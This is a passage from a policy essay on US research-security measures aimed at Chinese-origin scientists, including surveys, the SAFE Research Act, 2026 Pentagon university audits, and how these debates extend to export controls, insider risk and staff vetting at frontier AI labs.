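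Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues published the other major survey, *Caught in the crossfire*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in 2023. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, a period that included the dismissal of the case against Chen and the end of the China Initiative, and covered 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists in tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey had no comparison group, and because it was run through the Asian American Scholar Forum, it may over-represent people already concerned about the issue.

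Of the 72 percent who felt unsafe, about two-thirds cited government investigations, but almost as many cited anti-Asian hatred and violence, which had become much more visible during the pandemic. The figure therefore cannot be attributed to policy alone, but the answers about grants are easier to connect with it. About 45 percent of the scientists who had previously held federal grants now avoided applying for them, and most of this group said they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. The disclosure prosecutions are an obvious source of that fear, and street violence would not explain it.

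### Departures and output

Many people who think about emigrating never do, so Xie and colleagues tracked actual departures using the institutional addresses on more than 200 million scientific papers. They counted Chinese-origin scientists who had begun their careers at American institutions and later published from addresses abroad, and found 900 in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose faster after 2018, and the share going to China grew from about half to about two-thirds.

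This is good evidence that more scientists were leaving, but weaker evidence of why. The increase sped up in 2018, which fits the claim that investigations drove people away, but departures had been rising for years before the China Initiative began. The number of Chinese-origin scientists in the United States had also grown, so departures would have increased even if each scientist's chance of leaving had stayed the same. China was offering returning scientists money, laboratories and senior posts, and its universities were improving. The pandemic's effect on the last two years of data is hard to untangle, since family separation and the extreme difficulty of traveling to China could have encouraged some people to move back and prevented others from doing so.

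*The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, by Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024), addresses some of these problems by using a comparison group. The researchers examined the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to study the effects of the investigations into foreign ties that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018. These investigations overlapped with the China Initiative but were separate from it. The researchers compared US-based scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the researchers accounted for the papers' impact.

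The pandemic disrupted both groups, so it can explain the difference only if it disrupted work with China more. It may have, because China kept its borders nearly closed for longer than most countries did. Chinese recruitment is a less likely explanation here, since the study covers scientists of every background who had Chinese collaborators. The result also suggests that the harm extended beyond Chinese-origin scientists.

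### The SAFE Research Act

In 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed to cut off federal money for research partnerships that could help the Chinese military, including ones that scientists had openly declared. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would have barred every federal research agency from funding a scientist who was "affiliated with a hostile foreign entity" or who had research collaborators who were. The House added the measure, called the SAFE Research Act, to its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill.

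The ban would have lasted for five years after a scientist ended the connection, but connections ended within 90 days of the bill's passage would not have counted, according to Zhang (2025), in *House Proposes Banning Federal Funds for Researchers with ‘Hostile’ Foreign Ties*. Applicants would have had to list five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A separate provision would have denied defence funding to whole universities with partners on various government lists. Agency heads could have granted waivers.

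Moolenaar relied on his committee's reports about defence-funded work with Chinese partners, joint institutes linked to the Chinese military, and federal money for Chinese graduate students. "These collaborations empower China's military", he said. Stanford's "no secrets" reply doesn't address this argument, which doesn't depend on theft or concealment.

The main associations of research universities, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), asked Congress in a letter on 15 October 2025 to remove the measure. They accepted that security requires banning some collaborations, but objected that the definitions were broad enough to cover study-abroad programmes, conferences and work with a former student who had gone home to China because a US visa required it. They said universities would in effect have to end all dealings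 with many foreign institutions. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, gave the example of a "teaching relationship", which the measure prohibited although a 2022 law had expressly exempted it, Zhang reported.

The associations also argued that partnerships let American scientists see what China is doing in fields where it leads, and that ending them "foists a blindfold on the United States". They quoted the Defense Department's own guidance that the benefits of open research "greatly outweigh any security benefit" from controls on fundamental research. They preferred the Department's existing practice of assessing each project's risk.

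Their argument about authorship was less convincing. They wrote that scientists credit the use of someone else's data or results with co-authorship, and that the measure would punish them for it retroactively. But scientists normally credit published work with a citation, and co-authorship usually means that people worked together. Two publishers' groups, STM and AAP (2025), made a similarly unconvincing argument when they warned that treating joint papers as presumptive evidence of collaboration would penalise citation. The measure could still have been harsh on existing collaborators, because a scientist can resign from a post within 90 days but can't undo a paper published three years ago.

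Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson, who had organised the Stanford letters, wrote to the armed services committees on 29 October. More than 750 researchers from 210 institutions signed their letter, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025). The professors argued that the measure would isolate American researchers and discourage talented people from coming. The Forum had separately warned that vague definitions would invite biased enforcement against scientists of Chinese descent. Even fair enforcement would probably have affected these scientists more, since someone who studied in China is more likely to have written papers with old classmates there and to have travelled there in the past five years.

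The opponents disagreed about what to accept instead. Since 2019 the Defense Department has had to publish the Section 1286 list, which names foreign institutions that it considers a risk to American research. An existing rule stopped the Department from funding fundamental research by anyone who received support from an institution on that list. On 3 November AAU and APLU urged Congress to renew the rule, calling it "carefully considered". The Seismological Society of America's *Oppose Restrictive Research Collaboration Language* (2025) objected to the Senate's version of the same rule as well as to the SAFE Research Act. The society cited a 1985 presidential directive under which the government should leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and use classification when it needs control. It also pointed out that earthquake warning and nuclear test monitoring depend on data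 from other countries.

Congress largely sided with the universities. Negotiators left the SAFE Research Act out of the final defence bill, published in early December. The APS was among the measure's opponents (McKenzie, 2025, *What the NDAA Holds in Store for Science*). The negotiators also dropped a Senate ban on contracts between defence-funded universities and certain foreign entities, but renewed for a year the rule based on the Section 1286 list. The House passed the bill by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December (Agarwal, 2025, *House Passes FY26 NDAA*).

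The Asian American Scholar Forum's *Victory for American Research* (2025) credited "concerted advocacy efforts", including the letter from Kivelson and Michelson. The letters may have helped, but the measure was already vulnerable. The Senate had never adopted it, no committee had debated it in detail, and the House had passed its version of the defence bill along party lines.

In 2026 the idea behind it returned in other forms, including Moolenaar's SIRA Act. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation, which had been approving projects with restricted institutions case by case, moved to ban all such projects and any work with those institutions' employees. The agency could do this without a new law from Congress.

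### The Pentagon audits of 2026

On 17 August 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, also used its own authority to order 30 universities to review their ties with institutions on the Section 1286 list and with organisations linked to "rebranded Confucius Institutes". These institutes are the successors of Chinese-sponsored cultural centres on American campuses. The universities had until 31 August to audit these collaborations, assess whether sensitive research was exposed and report what they had done, including any partnerships they had ended. The Department of War (2026) announced that the universities' eligibility for future federal research money depended on doing this.

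The list had 130 institutions, 88 of them in mainland China. Recent additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, two of the country's leading universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). The Department did not publicly name the 30 American universities or explain how it had chosen them. An official gave the names to a DefenseScoop reporter, according to *Pentagon probes 30 U.S. academic institutions for potential ties to adversaries* (2026). The 30 included MIT, Harvard, Berkeley and Southern Illinois University, but not Stanford.

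Moolenaar welcomed the order. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Pentagon right to order national security audits of federally funded research*, he called for "real consequences" for universities that repeatedly ignored security guidelines, and the committee noted that many of the 30 had appeared in its earlier investigations. That may explain the selection, although the Department did not confirm it.

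University leaders said little in public. Harvard, MIT and Johns Hopkins did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (ABC News, 2026). Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* reported that other enquiries also went unanswered and that losing Pentagon grants could close entire research groups.

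Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents college and university presidents, objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence, though she did not argue that the list itself was wrong. She said the council had helped create the list during Trump's first term and that most of the council's members had since moved away from research partnerships with the listed institutions. She worried that the government would hold universities responsible for partnerships that predated the list.

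On 19 October the Department announced that all 30 universities had "fully mitigated" their relationships with listed institutions (*Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities*, 2026). It counted more than 80 "termination-related actions" and praised seven universities, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, for going beyond "minimum compliance". In *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, Peck (2026) also attributed the cuts to the Pentagon's demand.

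The Department's count doesn't show how many of the partnerships involved sensitive work, or whether any had led to a loss of technology. It includes cases where universities cut ties as a precaution with organisations that were not on the list. Some of these decisions may have been prudent, since the list keeps growing and could later include a current partner. They also show a chilling effect, because universities gave up relationships that the list did not require them to end.

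## Whether the arguments apply to AI research security

In 2026 members of Congress and the Trump administration extended the dispute to artificial intelligence (AI). Universities publish most of their work on AI, but frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, keep much of theirs secret. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training, are especially valuable because whoever copies them has the model. The MIT, Stanford and APS letters were about universities, so it isn't obvious that their arguments apply to the secret work at frontier labs.

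### The measures and demands of 2026

On 13 January 2026, eleven Republican senators led by Tom Cotton and Mike Lee wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, asking him to bar Chinese citizens from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The ban would cover access to "any national laboratory site, information, or technology" (Office of Senator Cotton, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The senators wanted to protect the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use the laboratories' expertise in the AI race with China. About 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, received approval for access in the 2024 fiscal year.

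Cotton and Lee wrote to Wright again in June, citing about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment in 2025 (Office of Senator Lee, 2026). They also asked whether Chinese nationals had access to export-controlled technology, so their figures don't show how many were doing sensitive work. Democrats were blocking the senators' bill on the subject, the GATE Act, in committee, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Lee, 2026).

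On 29 April, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed, how many of those could access model weights, and whether any roles were too sensitive for Chinese nationals to hold. They also asked how many people of any nationality had such access, and they did not call for a ban. The Office of Senator Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the full text. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) noted that lawmakers were now looking at insiders as well as hackers.

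The Pentagon's plan applies to academics. In January the Pentagon directed its digital and AI office to identify tools for "automated vetting and continuous monitoring" and to create a common database of research grants, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET. The inspector general had found that the Department was not checking researchers' disclosures because it had two people overseeing more than 27,000 awards. About 80 percent of the Air Force transactions in the inspector general's sample lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships.

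The most drastic measure came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. US export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. It treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The order therefore cut off Anthropic's foreign employees, including those working in the United States. The company could not screen customers by nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

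The order arose from concerns about the model, not suspicion of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Department's export-control bureau, said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

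The legal basis was unusual. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to people of every foreign nationality. The Department had also advised companies for years that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

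In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In an August letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration how it would avoid disrupting the work of foreign employees who pose no security risk.

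A Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access to the company's best models just as a Chinese one did, so the order did not single out Chinese-origin scientists. But it stopped foreign employees from using those models because of a flaw they had no part in.

### Secrets and theft

Steven Kivelson and Peter Michelson argued that nobody can steal secrets from a campus that produces none. Their argument applies about as well to publishable AI research as to physics. A professor who publishes a new training method makes it available to everyone, including readers in China, though unpublished data and ideas still need some protection.

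The argument fails for model weights and unreleased models. Grassley and Banks compared stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint. The comparison is apt because the thief doesn't have to pay to train the model.

China also has growing reasons to steal AI technology. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that leading models now offer an advantage in hacking, and that China can't find out what an unreleased model can do without stealing it. But Lohn described China's incentives as mixed, because its government blocks American AI services and favours domestic chips.

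The case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google, shows the danger from insiders is real. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* does not list model weights among the stolen secrets. While still at Google, Ding was founding an AI company in China and telling investors he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

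In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, in which he said he planned to help China reach an international level of computing power.

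Judge Vince Chhabria found this insufficient and threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, but upheld those for theft, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, and thought the evidence suggested only an intent "to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Miller reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

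This is much stronger evidence of theft than prosecutors produced in the China Initiative's academic cases. But four months before Chhabria's ruling, Grassley and Banks cited the conviction as an example of espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. The ruling undercuts that claim, and an employee of any nationality might steal for money.

National laboratories are a mixed case because they do both secret work and unclassified research. The eleven senators' proposed ban would cover both, although the case for it is much weaker when the results are meant for publication.

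### Judging people by proxies

The Stanford professors complained in 2021 that investigators treated a connection with China as grounds for suspicion. Toby Smith, a senior vice president of the Association of American Universities, has made the same objection to the Pentagon's automated vetting. He told C4ISRNET that investigators under the China Initiative had mistaken co-authorship for direct contact and old ties for current ones. He warned that AI systems trained on publication and affiliation records "can inherit the same flawed assumptions".

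Smith was responding to errors in a September 2025 report that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had prepared partly with AI tools. The committee alleged that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. It named a state-backed laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a paper on single-electron transistors, by an author with Chinese military ties, as a Pentagon project, when the paper only referred to work that the US military had funded.

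Two errors don't show how reliable the other findings were, and it isn't clear whether software or staff made them. Both fit Smith's description, since each came from inferring a relationship from a name or a reference. They could also have consequences, because the Pentagon's January directive orders a year-long damage assessment that includes cases the committee flagged.

Two former intelligence officials gave C4ISRNET a more favourable view of automation. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, said the volume of research and duplicate alerts makes automation necessary, but he wanted human analysts to judge context and intent. Jeffrey Stoff, who now campaigns for tighter research security, would use AI for laborious tasks such as checking disclosure forms against lists of restricted organisations. He thought the Pentagon still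 needed more people who know the language, the culture and the rules, because software can't detect every harmful tie.

Smith, Cattler and Stoff therefore agree that people should make the final decision, and the Pentagon also describes its tools as an aid to human experts. Secrecy is the harder problem, because a researcher can't correct a false match without knowing about it. Gisela Perez Kusakawa, who directs the Asian American Scholar Forum, complained that the Pentagon had not explained what data the tools would use, which added to fears of ethnic profiling. The Pentagon replied that it does not disclose its criteria.

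Automated vetting could be fairer than the investigation of Anming Hu in one respect. It can check every funded researcher the same way, whereas an FBI agent picked out Hu after a tip and a Google search. But if the criteria give weight to any link with China, the tools will still flag Chinese-origin scientists more often.

Smith compared automated vetting with the China Initiative. His warning and Kusakawa's were about academics with military funding, and they don't settle how frontier labs should treat staff who handle secret models.

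### The talent argument

The professors' warning that suspicion drives scientists away has mixed support in AI. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at that year's NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The study judged origin roughly, by where the researchers had earned their undergraduate degrees. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere.

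That is close to the historical rate of about 90 percent for Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates. It suggests the China Initiative did not cause an exodus of leading AI researchers, although the sample is small and covers people who were already successful. But even a few departures can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models many American startups now use.

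The evidence on new arrivals is more worrying for the United States, but Sheehan and Zhuang call it limited. C4ISRNET cites an Economist tally in which about 30 percent of NeurIPS authors educated in China were still in China in 2019, compared with 58 percent in 2022 and 68 percent in 2025.

This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer people were leaving China. Chinese-origin researchers grew from 29 percent of the conference's authors in 2019 to nearly half in 2022, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Combining the two figures suggests that Chinese-origin researchers working outside China made up roughly a fifth of all authors in both years. Much of the change may therefore reflect the growth of research inside China. Sheehan and Zhuang mention the prosecutions as one source of unease, along with visa delays, the pandemic and better jobs in China, but their data don't show how much each contributed.

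The talent argument is most persuasive against broad bans. About 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to an estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Lohn wants AI developers to prove they can protect their technology before receiving public support, but also wants the country to attract and keep foreign researchers. These aims are compatible if the strictest rules apply only to the few people who have access to the most valuable secrets.

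### Ethnicity, citizenship and Chinese law

The university letters were about ancestry, but export law depends on citizenship and immigration status. Gang Chen is a US citizen, so neither the June order nor the proposed laboratory ban would have applied to him. A government can therefore restrict Chinese citizens' access to a technology without treating Americans of Chinese descent as suspects.

Grassley and Banks blurred this distinction. They asked companies to count Chinese nationals, but supported the request with a report that China's security ministry targets "ethnic Chinese" and that people with family or financial ties to China are especially vulnerable to pressure. Citizenship is a poor test of whether someone can be pressured through relatives. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to coerce than a Chinese citizen with no close family in China. Ancestry is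 an even worse test, since many Americans of Chinese descent have no family or financial ties to China. Asking about each person's ties would make more sense.

In their June letter, Cotton and Lee argued for focusing on citizenship itself because, they wrote, China's National Intelligence Law obliges every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to cooperate with the country's intelligence services on demand. Their argument doesn't depend on scientists being disloyal, because an honest scientist could face the same demand. It also explains why they distrust vetting, which examines a person's past and so can't reveal what a government may require later.

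A legal duty doesn't show how often China uses it, or how well China can enforce it against someone abroad. China can also threaten people's relatives without relying on any law, even if those people have become American citizens. The eleven senators overstated their case in January when they described Chinese nationals at the laboratories as people "who will turn everything they know over to the CCP". China could compel them to share information, but it isn't certain to do so, and the harm would depend on what each person knows.

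### Vetting by access

Just Security, a website on national security law, carries a proposal that starts from what an employee can reach. Defence contractors and chipmakers have long used "technology control plans", written procedures for deciding who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Under the proposal, frontier labs would adopt such plans and match the depth of vetting to the damage a person could do:

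- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government restricted lists.
- People who test unreleased models, or run evaluations of their hacking or weapons abilities, would face a review of their travel, contacts and financial ties.
- The few who could copy raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and criteria adapted from government security clearances.

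This partly answers the eleven senators' complaint that the Energy Department has too many Chinese visitors to vet, since only some would need a deep investigation. It helps less with people who conceal their affiliations, so labs also need controls that apply to every employee, such as the proposal's logging of prompts to internal models and their outputs.

A review of "substantive contacts" still relies on proxies for Chinese origin. It counts regular travel to China and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, which would describe many people who are only visiting their parents. Unlike a ban, a review lets the reviewer consider the explanation.

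California law also complicates the proposal, because an employer that commissions an investigative report on a worker must disclose the nature of the inquiry, obtain permission and offer a copy. The proposal would let the government withhold sensitive counterintelligence findings and give the company only a recommendation. That would protect intelligence sources, but it could leave employees unable to challenge a mistake, as with the Pentagon's undisclosed criteria.

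The security risk a researcher poses depends heavily on her job. Suppose a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, whose parents live in Shanghai, writes AI papers at an American university. Chinese intelligence could demand everything she knows, but would mostly get results she was about to publish. Export rules generally exempt this kind of research. Her university and funders have good reason to ask about her other posts and income, but little reason to keep her out of the laboratory.

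She then joins a frontier lab to test unreleased models. These often have fewer restrictions than public versions, and could give her controlled information in response to her questions even if the models themselves are not controlled. Under the Just Security proposal, the lab would review her foreign ties and log her work. It would probably exclude her from tests meant to produce weapons-related information, because US policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for military technical data. Other controlled work might require a deemed-export licence, and she could not do that work while the government considered her application, but she could still do much of the job.

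Finally, she applies for a role that would let her copy model weights. A single copy would give away the whole model, and prosecution could not reliably recover it. She can't rely on the "no secrets" argument here, and the risk of coercion through her parents matters much more than it did at the university. The lab might reasonably refuse her the role without accusing her of anything. It should ask the same questions of an American citizen with parents in Shanghai. It should also prevent employees with no ties to China from copying the weights unnoticed, since they could sell them too.
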